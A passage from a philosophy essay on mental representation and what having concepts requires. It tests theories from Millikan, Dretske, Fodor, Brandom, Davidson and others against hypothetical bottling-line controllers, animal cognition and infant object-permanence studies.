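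This condition rules out much of the information that the system never uses, but it does not solve the frog problem. The frog's tongue comes out for flies, bees and pellets alike, so its use of the signal does not favour "fly" over "fly, bee or pellet" as the content. The condition also admits many ordinary links in causal chains, as the dispute over Watt's governor showed. It does let us ask what would have to be true for the behaviour a state produces to succeed, as well as what causes the state, though answering that question requires some standard of success.

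### Having a function

Ruth Millikan found such a standard in biology. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* credits her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, with the first full formulation of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain representation by biological function. On her view, a part's proper function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A part can have a function that it seldom performs. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, though very few do. A theory of error needs this distinction between what a part is for and what it reliably does.

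Millikan applies the idea to whatever uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Two seconds of waggling straight up might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, such flights helped colonies survive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance has the content that nectar is 400 metres away towards the sun. If the flowers have since withered, the dance is false, even though each bee behaves as it should. Similarly, the frog's cells helped its ancestors when the moving object was food. A pellet also makes them fire, but pellets don't help explain why frogs have these cells, so firing at one is an error.

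In 1988, Dretske adopted a related account for learned behaviour. For example, an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because a peanut then appears there. The light's connection with the peanut explains why the habit took hold, and Dretske holds that this connection fixes the content of the new internal state. A state can thus acquire a function through learning within one animal's lifetime, rather than through evolution.

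Function makes error possible, but it does not always determine a single content. Where frogs evolved, flies, frog food and small dark moving things were largely the same objects, so each description fits the history of successful catches. Millikan's emphasis on what made the behaviour succeed favours "food". Karen Neander, another teleosemanticist, favours a content closer to "small dark moving thing", because the visual cells' own function is to respond to such objects. On her reading, those cells do not err when they respond to a pellet, although the frog still gets no food. Shea requires a content to be only as exact as explanations of success and failure need, and the contents of a frog's representations may be no more exact than that.

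### The removed bottle

In a designed machine, the designers' reasons for including a part can play the role of evolutionary history. Suppose the tracking machine's three cells read pass, fail, pass (0 1 0), and a worker lifts the failed bottle off the belt by hand. The controller receives no signal that the bottle is gone, and the bottles behind the gap are all good.

| Moment | Three cells | Where the failed bottle would be | Ejector |
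|---|---|---|---|
| Worker removes the bottle | 0 1 0 | one step past the camera | still |
| Next belt step | 0 0 1 | two steps past the camera | still |
| Step after that | 0 0 0 | at the ejector | fires at nothing |

We can explain the wasted stroke by saying that the register wrongly represented a failed bottle as being at that place. The cells were in the same state as if the bottle were still there, in which case the stroke would not have been wasted. The error was that the cells no longer matched the belt. We can use this explanation to predict when the arm will fire and to find two remedies. The worker could have cleared the bit when removing the bottle, or an engineer could add a sensor beside the arm. The explanation also covers errors with different physical causes, such as a smear on the camera lens that makes a good bottle look cracked. The arm again fires when it should not,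 because a cell represents a failed bottle where there is none.

The register's function determines whether the bit becomes false when the bottle is lifted off the belt. The designers included the register so that the arm would hit failed bottles, and the arm can do that only if a failed bottle is there. On another reading, the bit means only that the camera failed a bottle at the corresponding earlier step, which remains true after the bottle is removed. The bit does correlate better with the camera's past verdict than with the bottle's present position, so the same problem arises here as with the frog. But recording past verdicts would be the bits' function only if they fed something like a file of quality statistics instead of the arm, and in that case removing a bottle would not make them false.

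The bit can still be both a record and an instruction to fire. Millikan allows that a simple signal can describe a situation and also direct a response, as a bee's dance reports nectar and sends other bees to it. The machine carried out the instruction correctly, but the description that was supposed to justify it was false.

The timed machine's stroke at an empty place has no comparable explanation. The full explanation is that two seconds passed and there was no bottle. Calling the end of the countdown a false signal that a bottle had arrived adds nothing to this, because the countdown would have ended at that moment whatever was on the belt. The machine has no other state that it should have been in and that would have kept the capper up.

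The length of the interval is a better candidate for a representation, because a technician may have set it to match the spacing of the bottles, and it would then be wrong on a slower belt. But when a single bottle is missing from an otherwise regular belt, the capper comes down where there is no bottle even though the interval is right, so no false state explains the mistake.

### Exploiting a structure

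An account based on past success has trouble with states that have never occurred before. For example, a bee may dance at exactly 42.5 degrees when no bee has danced at that angle before. Millikan answers that bees evolved to respond to a whole system, in which the angle of any dance from the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. The new dance gets its content from its place in that system. Similarly, a traveller can use a map to find the distance between two towns even if nobody has ever travelled between them.

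A structural correspondence is a match between two sets of relations, and such matches are easy to find. Three coffee cups in a row on the controller's lid correspond to three bottles in a row on the belt, but the cups don't represent the bottles. Shea therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the matching relations among its internal states, and this sensitivity must help explain the system's success. One of his main examples is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain in which different cells fire when the rat is in different places. Connections among the cells correspond to distances among the places, and the rat can use these connections to work out a route to food.

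The tracking machine exploits a very simple correspondence. Let p(c) be the place on the belt that cell c stands for. When the belt moves, each bottle goes to the next place and each bit goes to the next cell, so that

p(next cell after c) = next place after p(c).

The machine relies on this correspondence every time it shifts a bit. If the belt slips forward one step without triggering a shift, every bit is matched with the place behind the bottle it came from. The arm will then miss the bad bottle and knock a good one behind it into the bin. Because of the same correspondence, three failure bits in a row would represent three failed bottles in a row, even if the line has never produced such a sequence.

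For Shea, a system can perform its functions by exploiting either correlation or correspondence, so correspondence is not a fourth test that every representation must pass. A dashboard light, for example, can represent low fuel without being part of any map. The four machines compare as follows.

| Machine and state | Information | Use | Function | Exploited correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
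| Timed: the countdown | Only about when a bottle is due | Yes | To time the strokes | No |
| Sensor: the detector's signal | Yes, about objects in the beam | Yes | To signal a bottle | No |
| Tracking: the row of bits | Yes, about each inspected bottle | Yes | To mark failed bottles until they reach the arm | Yes, cell order matches bottle order |
| Planning: a sequence of symbols | About the work to come, if the line obeys it | Yes | To set the order of work | Yes, symbol order matches work order |

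Function also helps decide whether the sensor machine's signal is false when a glove sets it off. The designers installed the beam so that the capper would come down on bottles, so the signal plausibly represents a bottle and is false when a glove triggers it. An engineer who bought the same part as a general obstacle detector could say instead that the signal was correct. The planning machine's sequence, unlike the other states, directs the work more than it describes it. If a station breaks down, the sequence is unfulfilled, not false. But the machine must also store which station does which job. If workers swap the capper and the labeller without updating that record, the record is false, and the machine sends bottles to the wrong station.

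### Whose function counts?

The functions of all four machines come from engineers. Daniel Dennett used a vending machine to ask whether this matters. A device in the machine enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes because the device's builders and users want it to detect quarters. Now someone moves the machine to Panama, where the local quarter-balboa, which American mints struck from the same stock, has the same size, weight and material. The device responds just as before, but there it is right to accept a quarter-balboa and wrong to accept a US quarter.

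Dennett follows Millikan in holding that selection determines when the content of Q changes, so the content can differ even when nothing inside the machine does. If a soft-drink company in Panama chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then the first one it accepts is already a correct detection. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although its acceptances will soon acquire a meaning if somebody notices that the device is useful and starts using it.

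When Dennett brought up the example in a discussion, Fodor called it irrelevant. He said that artefacts have only derived intentionality, meaning that their states are about things only because of what people intend, as with ink marks on a page. On this view, human thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett replied that human beings are also products of a design process, natural selection, so their intentionality is derived too. He accepted the consequence that when the evidence supports two accounts of a state's function equally well, there is no deeper fact about what the state means, whether in a vending machine or in a person. Many philosophers find this hard to believe about their own thoughts.

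Dretske took a position between them. He thought that a machine could acquire aboutness of its own by learning, though it could not have it at the moment of its construction. Shea describes a toy vehicle that shows how this might work. The vehicle moves along a line on which there is a power source. One register, r, tracks the vehicle's distance from the start of the line, and another, t, holds a target. The difference between them,

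δ = t − r,

drives the wheels, so the vehicle stops when r equals t. At first t changes at random. When the vehicle happens to stop at the power source and recharges, t keeps the value it has, and from then on the vehicle returns to the same spot. No engineer chose that value. The vehicle's own success in recharging fixed it. If noise later disturbs r, the vehicle stops in the wrong place and fails to recharge, and we can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresented its position.

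Suppose an earthquake in a workshop throws together an exact copy of the vehicle. Because his theory relies on history, Shea accepts that the copy's states would represent nothing at first, although it would move just as the original does. He argues that until the copy has done something that helps it keep going, there is no basis for calling one stopping place a success and another a failure, so there is nothing for representation to explain. Recharging a few times would provide that basis. This view is easier to accept than a theory that requires a long evolutionary history, but it still has the drawback of making content depend on facts that have no effect on the machine's next movement.

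A borrowed function is enough to make sense of error in the bottling machines. The arm wastes its stroke on the empty place no matter who gave the register its function. But a borrowed function cannot show that the error matters to the machine, because only the factory's owners lose anything by it. Someone who thinks representation requires a system to have interests of its own will exclude all four machines, while Shea explicitly includes computers and control devices among the systems that can process representations.

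### Where to set the bar

William Ramsey argued in 2007 that a state can carry information, be used and have a function without being a representation. His example is a rifle. Squeezing the trigger moves the firing pin, which ignites the primer, and the explosion drives out the bullet. The pin's movement carries information about the trigger, the rifle uses it, and the designers intended it to do this. By the function theory, the pin could represent that someone has pulled the trigger. Ramsey objects that calling it a representation adds nothing to the causal description. He requires a representation to do a job that we can recognise as representing, and he thinks that simple detectors fail this requirement while internal maps and models can meet it. By this standard, the sensor machine's signal would only be a relay. The row of bits has a better claim to be a representation, because the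 controller uses it as a small running model of the belt.

Ramsey's distinction between maps and detectors is hard to maintain. Alex Morgan objected in 2014 that detectors also have a structural correspondence with what they detect. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat depends on that match. If using such a correspondence is enough for representation, some detectors are representations. Otherwise, Ramsey has to explain what a map does that a thermostat doesn't.

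Shea's test is similar, but systems can meet it to different degrees. Talk of content should explain a system's behavior better than merely tracing the causes from the input, through the mechanism, to the output. It does this when the system reaches the same distant result by many routes, because the content then captures what the routes have in common. The rifle fails the test, and Shea argues that a bacterium also fails if it contains a tiny magnet and swims wherever the earth's magnetic field points it. The tracking machine is close to the borderline, because many kinds of defect lead to the same bit, but there is only one camera and one response. Talk of content helps to explain the machine's mistakes, though an engineer with a wiring diagram could manage without it. Frances Egan, who regards content as a gloss that theorists put on a mechanism, would say much the same of far more complicated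 systems.

Fodor proposed a higher threshold in a 1986 paper on why paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, have no mental representations. A paramecium responds to properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light. People can also respond to the property of being a crumpled shirt, which figures in no law of nature. Fodor argued that a creature can respond to such a property only by inferring it from others that its senses can detect, and that inference requires representations. The timed machine doesn't respond to any property of the bottles, and the sensor machine responds only to blocked light. The tracking machine may meet the threshold, however, since being "unacceptable to the factory" figures in no law of nature, and the camera's program has to work it out from patterns of brightness.

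That result suggests that Fodor's threshold is lower than it looks, because an inspection program may consist of a few fixed comparisons. His own later theory also creates a difficulty, because it explains the content of a thought by lawful connections between a property and the thoughts it causes. If a law connects crumpled shirts with thoughts about crumpled shirts, then being a crumpled shirt does figure in a law, and the contrast with the paramecium becomes hard to draw.

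Tyler Burge (2010) holds that representation begins with perception, and that the mark of perception is constancy. A plate looks round from many angles even though its image on the retina is usually an ellipse, and a white wall looks white in both sunlight and shade. In each case, the visual system separates a lasting feature of the object from the changing stimulation at the eye. Burge uses "sensory registration" for states that carry information and have a biological function but don't involve this capacity. He argues that biologists can fully explain such states without considering whether they are accurate, because their functions serve survival, which doesn't always require accuracy.

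The sensor machine has no constancy of this kind, since its signal follows the light at the detector. But engineers can get a simple form of constancy cheaply. The brightness of a surface in the camera's image is roughly the strength of the light, L, multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects. If a label reflects a fraction a and the belt beside it a fraction b, then

(L × a) / (L × b) = a / b,

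and the ratio stays the same when a lamp dims. It would be strange if one division turned a machine that represented nothing into one that did. Burge could answer that real perception involves much richer constancies, but then he needs to say how rich they must be. His condition also fits the register poorly. The bits store results after the camera has finished its work, so constancy is not something we should expect of them, and yet they can be false in a way that explains what the machine does. Burge may be right about where perception starts. The removed bottle gives us a reason to let representation start earlier.

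### Must a representation hold without exception?

Smithers (2025) set a far stricter standard in *repetition vs intelligence*, posted in July to Humanist, an email discussion list for the digital humanities. He denied that language models represent the meanings of words. He granted that the relations between a model's lists of numbers may correspond to how words occur together, but wrote that representation also requires one rule that maps the meaning of every piece of text to its list and back again, "in all cases without exception". Everything the model does to the lists must also preserve this match, he argued.

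Rovira and Egan (2025) posted separate comments in *repetition vs intelligence* four days later. Gabriel Egan (not the philosopher Frances Egan) objected that human language and the human mind would fail this standard too. People regularly misread "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. If occasional failures disqualified a system, people would not represent anything either. He also accused Smithers of holding that machines could never deal in meanings, but conceded a few days later that Smithers had not said so (Egan 2025, also in *repetition vs intelligence*).

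Egan is right about the demand as Smithers worded it. A state that can never fail to match the world can never misrepresent it, and Dretske's strict definition had the same problem with the frog. Smithers also gives a milder standard in his post, that the representations in a well-built system should "always happen well enough" in the conditions it was designed for. This is reasonable advice to an engineer who wants to rely on a system, but a state can fail to meet this standard and still be a representation.

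On a more charitable reading, Smithers requires that a given state always have the same meaning, not that the state always be true. The tracking machine meets this requirement, because a 1 in the last cell always means a failed bottle one step before the arm, even when a worker has taken the bottle away. It is doubtful that every representational system needs so uniform a code, since the misread sentence suggests that people's own processing sometimes assigns the wrong meaning to words. Egan's reply does not refute Smithers's other claim. A correspondence between lists of numbers and patterns of words does not amount to representation until someone shows that the model uses it and that something, such as design or training, makes some of the model's states correct and others mistaken.

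## What does having a concept require beyond representing something?

When a worker lifts the failed bottle off the belt, the tracking machine's bit becomes false, so the bit arguably represents something. But the machine can do far less than an operator who thinks "that bottle is cracked". She can wonder whether the next bottle is cracked too, conclude that this one will leak, or change her mind when she finds a hair on the camera lens. Most philosophers think that having a concept involves some further ability of this kind, but they disagree about which one. Genone, in a review of *The Conceptual Mind*, writes that hardly any basic scientific notion causes more controversy among experts than concepts.

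### Recombining the parts of a thought

Gareth Evans proposed the best-known requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Evans reasoned that thinking "the bottle is full" draws on two separate abilities, one for thinking of the bottle and one for thinking of something as full. If someone could think that the bottle was full, and could think about the crate, but could not entertain the thought that the crate was full, she would have a fixed response to full bottles rather than a general idea of fullness.

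A thinker with ideas of 20 things and 30 properties can use these 50 abilities to form 600 thoughts by pairing each thing with each property. If thoughts can also contain other thoughts, as in "the operator thinks that the bottle is full", the number of possible thoughts has no upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this open-endedness among the main reasons for thinking that concepts are mental representations.

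The planning machine meets the constraint easily. Its record of the line might list the first station as filling and the second as closing. If workers swap the stations, an engineer can enter that the first closes and the second fills, and the machine will plan accordingly. It can also form the nonsensical instruction FILL LABEL. Evans did not require thinkers to combine ideas of such mismatched kinds. Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that he didn't need this exemption, because people can think that Julius Caesar is a prime number, even if only to deny it.

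Even the tracking machine can represent a good bottle in the first position and a bad one in the second if it can represent the reverse.

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, explains why this is a modest achievement. On a weak reading of the constraint, a system only has to form each combination if given the right stimulus. An animal that has represented a green fruit and a blue bug would represent a blue fruit if it saw one. On a stronger reading, the thinker can form new combinations without a stimulus to prompt them. The tracking machine meets only the weak version, because its cells cannot hold 0 1 0 unless the camera delivers those results. The planning machine may not do much better if it merely translates each order into symbols. If it tries out sequences nobody has ordered and rejects those that would close an empty bottle, it comes closer to the stronger version.

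The planning machine's success could mean that it has concepts or that the test is too easy. A program that prints every pairing of twenty nouns with thirty adjectives recombines its parts perfectly, but it has no thoughts about anything. English labels make the planning machine look more impressive than that program. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a name like G0034 instead and see whether anyone was still convinced. If an engineer changed BOTTLE to G0034 throughout the planning machine, it would run exactly as before.

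The generality constraint does not explain how a symbol gets its content, so meeting it cannot be enough for having a concept. Evans proposed it only as a necessary condition, and the machine's easy success does not count against that. Peter Carruthers, who defends the idea that insects have concepts, objected in 2009 that full generality is too much to require, and that a creature has structured thoughts if its ideas combine with some of its other ideas. Whether or not the constraint is necessary, recombination explains how the planning machine can fulfil an order it has never received, which the other three machines cannot do.

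### Knowing what follows

Recombination is something that all concepts are supposed to have in common, so it cannot explain what distinguishes the concept of a bottle from the concept of a crate. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke proposed to define each concept by the condition that a thinker must meet to have it. His simplest example is "and". It is the concept C for which a thinker must find three forms of inference compelling:

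p, q, therefore p C q

p C q, therefore p

p C q, therefore q

The thinker must find these inferences compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything else. The inferences also fix what C means, provided they never lead from truth to falsehood. For the first form, this requires "p C q" to be true whenever both parts are true. For the other two, it requires "p C q" to be false whenever either part is false. These two conditions give the truth table for "and".

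Suppose a controller releases a bottle only when one sensor detects that it is full and another that it is capped. The circuit that combines the two signals follows the first form, but it never works back from the combined signal to either part. The planning machine could follow all three forms with any of its symbols if an engineer gave it the rules. Whether it would find them compelling is much less clear, because Peacocke means that the thinker feels drawn to accept the conclusion. His condition for a concept like "red" refers to how things look to the thinker, so a machine without experiences could not meet it.

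Timothy Williamson has objected that experts can reject the inferences that are said to define a concept. For example, the logician Vann McGee argued in 1985 that "if p then q" and "p" do not always support "q". Before the 1980 US presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind both. It was reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. It was also reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. But it was not reasonable to believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter would almost certainly have won in that case. McGee may be wrong about the logic, but he plainly has the concept "if". Peacocke could reply that McGee still finds the inference compelling even though he rejects it, as people still see an optical illusion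 after they have learned the truth. Having the concept would then depend on a feeling that persists despite the thinker's own reasoning, which is even harder to look for in a machine.

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom also connect concepts with inference, but they do not give each concept a fixed list of inferences. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares a person who reports that a ball is red with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" in front of red things. Both respond reliably, but so do a thermostat and a lump of iron, which in a sense sorts its surroundings by rusting in some and not others. Unlike the person, the parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured". For Brandom, having a concept means being able to tell in practice what follows from applying it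 and what it follows from, so a thinker cannot have only one concept.

The sensor machine is like the parrot, because its signal brings down the capper and nothing else follows from it. The planning machine does better, because it treats a closed bottle as one it can no longer fill. It need not store this rule as a statement. Sellars thought that "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" needs no added premise "if it is raining, the streets will be wet". In his view, the content of its concepts already made the inference good, and accepting it was part of understanding them. A machine that never sends a closed bottle to the filler might then conform to the inference as well as one that looks up a rule.

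Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, adds that a report must also be a commitment, which others can use as a premise and the speaker may have to defend. He retells Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop. John finds that ties he calls green under the shop's new electric lights often turn out to be blue when he sees them in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green", which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without making the claim. An engineer could copy part of this by making the controller ignore the camera when the lamp above the belt is dim. But the controller would take no part in a practice where people challenge its verdicts and it has to defend or withdraw them.

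A common objection is that this view makes concepts impossible to share. A glassmaker draws many inferences about bottles that an operator doesn't. If all of them count, the two people have different concepts, and if only some count, we need a way to determine which. Brandom can answer that content depends on which inferences are correct, not on which ones a particular person draws. The same standard then applies to the operator and the glassmaker, although each has mastered only part of it. This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't specify how much of the standard a thinker must master, so it doesn't settle whether the planning machine's few rules about bottles are enough.

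### Recognising a mistake

John can hold back from calling the tie green because he knows that he might be wrong. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken, and that this understanding requires the concept of belief. "Rational Animals" (1982) gives the example of a person who believes that there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. He is surprised because he notices that his belief was false, which is itself a belief about a belief. Davidson then argued that the contrast between how things are and how someone takes them to be depends on language, because it arises when speakers interpret one another and find that they disagree about something they both have in view.

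Davidson also discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has run up a nearby maple. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, nothing the dog does seems to show whether it thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. Davidson added that a creature needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, before we have reason to call any of its beliefs a belief about a tree.

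All four machines fail this test because none of them has any representation of a belief. Davidson didn't exclude machines in principle, however. He left open whether the way computers come into existence is the only thing that keeps them from being rational.

Davidson's argument depends on a strong notion of surprise. Suppose engineers give the tracking machine a second sensor beside the ejector. Whenever the last cell indicates a bad bottle and the sensor detects no bottle, the machine sounds an alarm and clears the bit. It now compares its record with the world and corrects the record, without representing anything as a record or a belief. Davidson would deny that the alarm is surprise, and he would surely be right. But an animal could correct its beliefs in the same way, so he needs a separate reason to think every believer must be capable of surprise in the strong sense.

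### Concepts without language

Animals are a useful test case because many of them behave flexibly, but none can give reasons in words. In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, Allen and Hauser (1991) discuss an experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck a key when a picture contained a tree. The pigeons responded correctly to pictures of distant trees and parts of trees, and to near misses such as celery or a vine on a wall. Allen and Hauser disagree with the many researchers who concluded that pigeons have the concept of a tree. They point out that someone who knows nothing about cars could learn to sort distributors from other engine parts by shape and still lack the concept of a distributor.

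They distinguish recognising an X from recognising something as an X. Harvester ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, but they are responding to a few chemicals that a decaying body gives off. If an experimenter daubs a living ant with one of these, oleic acid, the others carry it away too. In their normal surroundings the ants do recognise dead ants, because only dead ants smell like that, but they do not recognise them as dead. People rely on many different signs of death and can revise them. Now that doctors can resuscitate patients, for example, the lack of a pulse is still evidence of death but no longer proof.

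Allen and Hauser derive two tests from this contrast, neither of which requires language. An animal with a concept should be able to gather information through different kinds of perception and use it in a range of situations. It should also be able to change what it treats as evidence. They describe an experiment with vervet monkeys, whose mothers recognise the distress calls of their own young. A researcher would play a mother the recorded call of her infant several days after it had died. If she searched, she might believe that the infant was only missing. If she ignored a call she would once have answered, this would suggest that she had registered the death. Allen and Hauser concede that a lack of response is hard to interpret, since the mother may not have heard the call or may have mistaken it for another infant's. They also accept that such tests can support the claim that an animal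 has some concept without settling exactly which one.

By these standards the sensor machine resembles the ants, since a glove in the beam triggers its response just as oleic acid triggers theirs. A better controller could combine readings from a camera, a scale and the beam, use them to fill, count and reorder bottles, and stop relying on the beam alone after a few encounters with gloves. Engineers could build a simple version fairly easily. Anyone who thinks it would still have no concept of a bottle has to name something else it lacks or argue that its flexibility is too narrow. The tests do not specify how much flexibility is enough.

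*Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (Newen and Bartels, 2007) places conceptual representations between nonconceptual and fully propositional ones, and argues that grey parrots and apes use them. The best-known grey parrot is Alex, whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for decades. When she showed him two objects, he could say whether they differed in colour, shape or material. Alex therefore treated red as one colour among others, and colour as one of several ways things can differ. These distinctions are part of the network that Brandom's imaginary parrot lacks. Alex did not defend his answers or ask Pepperberg to defend hers. That may matter to whether he was committed to his answers, but we can grant him a good deal of conceptual ability without such commitment.

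According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), Newen and Tobias Starzak later proposed four criteria for animal beliefs and credit chimpanzees, some dogs, scrub jays and crows with having them. The first criterion is the flexible use of information about the world. Paternoster and a colleague propose four psychological requirements for concepts in general: abstraction, directedness, the use of more than one sense, and "off-line processing", the ability to use a representation when the thing it represents is absent. They conclude that a concept needs both a role in inference and a mechanism that connects it with things in the world.

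### Having a concept while understanding little

Jerry Fodor thought the connection with the world was enough to give a concept its content. In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), he held that a person has the concept of a bottle if she has a mental symbol that is lawfully connected to bottles and that she can combine with other symbols in thought. She need not make any particular inference about bottles. He argued in part that nobody had found a principled way to separate the inferences that define a concept from those that merely reflect common knowledge. He also argued that a complex thought gets its content from its parts, and that much of what people associate with a concept does not combine in this way. For example, a typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

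Fodor allowed for error by requiring that false triggers depend on true ones. A cow on a dark night may make someone think "horse", but only because horses make them think it. Horses would still have that effect even if cows never did. The sensor machine's signal fails this test because gloves and bottles both trigger it by blocking the light, and neither effect depends on the other. On Fodor's theory, the signal is therefore about blocked light and not about bottles.

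The planning machine's symbols combine, as Fodor requires, but if operators type in every order, BOTTLE is dependably connected with bottles only through the operators. Fodor accepted connections that ran through instruments or other people. A good enough camera might therefore complete the machine's concept if it activated BOTTLE in front of bottles, and in front of other things only because it did so for bottles.

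Many philosophers think this asks for too little. On Fodor's view, someone could in principle have the concept of a bottle and believe nothing about bottles, not even that they are physical objects. It is hard to see what use such a concept would be. Fodor also had trouble explaining how people learn concepts. If the concept of a doorknob has no parts, a child cannot assemble it from simpler ones, yet children seem to acquire it from experience with doorknobs rather than, say, giraffes. Fodor devoted a good part of his book to this problem.

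Tyler Burge's 1979 argument also separates having a concept from understanding it well. In his example, a patient mistakenly tells a doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and experiences, growing up among people who use the word "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the pain in his thigh. There, the man would say the same words and be right, but he would not have a belief about arthritis, because nobody around him would have that concept. Since the man is the same internally in both cases, which concept he has must depend partly on how the people around him use the word. Philosophers call this view social externalism.

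The patient fails to infer that his thigh cannot have arthritis, which is a problem for any theory on which having a concept requires making a particular inference. Peacocke responded by distinguishing full possession of a concept from the looser conditions under which we can use someone's own word to ascribe a belief to them. The patient is less of a problem for Brandom, on whose account he can be committed to more than he realises. When the doctor corrects him, he accepts the correction rather than insisting that he was using the word in his own sense.

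The planning machine lacks this willingness to accept correction. An engineer chose the label BOTTLE, but the machine does not treat anyone's use of the English word as a standard for its own. If operators could tell it that a jar is not a bottle, and it then changed its plans for jars, it would have a small part of what Burge's patient has. Burge also set a limit on how little a speaker may understand. If someone thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, we do not conclude that he believes he has been drinking apes.

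Social externalism explains how someone who already thinks can share a concept he only half understands, as a patient can share his doctor's concept of arthritis. It does not show that picking up a word can make something without thoughts able to think. A parrot that learns to say "arthritis" in the doctor's waiting room doesn't acquire the doctor's concept. Anyone applying the argument to language models, which get all their words from people, therefore has to show first that the models use those words in something like the way the patient does.

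### "Concept" as a theoretical term

On a strict reading of Davidson, not even a chimpanzee has concepts, while a well-connected symbol in a controller might meet Fodor's criteria. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, suggests that we need not choose a single definition. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that people can define differently, so long as they make clear which capacities they mean and what those capacities explain. A demanding definition could include everything he finds in human deliberation, such as working memory, the ability to draw on many different stores of information, and control over one's own attention. A less demanding one could require only general-purpose combination. It would cover young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals, but having concepts in this sense would not bring the powerful forms of reasoning that the other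 capacities make possible.

Shea starts from examples of concepts, the elements of people's deliberate thoughts, and investigates what they are like. On this approach, even free recombination could turn out not to be essential to concepts. If research showed that these elements recombine only within limited domains, we would have learned something surprising about concepts and would not have to conclude that people lack them.

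Shea leaves open whether concepts form a sharp natural kind, in which case one definition would be better than the others, as the chemist's definition of gold is better than "heavy yellow metal". Even if they don't, our choice of what to call a concept doesn't change what a machine can do. The planning machine can recombine its symbols whatever we call them, and if the symbols have content, this explains how it can carry out an order to label the bottles before filling them. Recombination does not enable it to foresee that the filler may splash the labels and make the ink run. To foresee that, it would need to bring together what it has stored about fillers, paper and ink when the order mentions none of them.

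## What would show that a machine has the concept of an object, a process or an assembly line?

To find out whether a controller has the concept of a bottle, an engineer needs to know what thinking of something as a bottle involves and what a machine without the concept would do differently. A general theory of concepts isn't enough. Objects, processes and assembly lines are progressively harder to think about, because an object lasts through time, a process consists of stages that belong in an order, and an assembly line also has a purpose that somebody gave it.

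### The same bottle again

Suppose a bottle enters a covered stretch of the belt and a bottle comes out at the far end. Anyone who thinks it is the same bottle must accept that it existed while it was out of sight. In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that our idea of a single world in space depends on our willingness to re-identify things after a gap in observation. Without it, each period of observation would present a new set of places unconnected with the last. Strawson also distinguished being the same thing from being exactly alike, which matters on a bottling line because the bottles look alike.

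In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine suggests that a child may at first use "apple" as she uses "water", whenever some is around. In his view, she begins to talk about apples as objects only when she masters phrases like "that apple", "another apple" and "the same apple". Like counting, these phrases require her to know where one apple ends and the next begins.

A pack of cards can be counted as 52 cards, four suits or billions of molecules, so we have to choose what to count before we can count it. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, use this example to introduce sortals, the concepts that determine what counts as one thing, when it is the same thing again and when it stops existing. When a crusher flattens an old car, we can follow the metal along a continuous path, but at some point the car is gone and only a lump remains. A plastic bottle is still the same bottle after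 filling, capping and labelling, although each step changes how it looks, but it stops existing if the capper squashes it flat. Thinking of something as a bottle therefore takes more than following an object along its path.

A machine can count objects correctly without having the concept of an object. If an engineer attaches a counter to the sensor machine's light beam, the total will match the number of bottles as long as they pass one at a time. But the machine counts interruptions of the beam, so the total rises by several if someone rocks a single bottle back and forth in the beam, and by only one if two bottles pass pressed together.

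### What infants expect of hidden objects

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not try to lift a cloth from a toy they have just seen someone cover, and he concluded that they do not think of objects as continuing to exist when hidden. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suspected that the babies had trouble with the search itself, which requires lifting the cloth in order to reach the toy, so they designed a test that required only looking.

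Researchers showed 21 infants a wooden screen that swung up from the floor and over backwards through 180 degrees, until the infants' looking times had fallen by half. Then they put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had vanished. The researchers created this illusion with a one-way mirror. Infants who had lost track of the box should have looked longer at the short swing, because it was new. The infants instead looked longer at the full swing. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's way, and the infants showed no overall preference.

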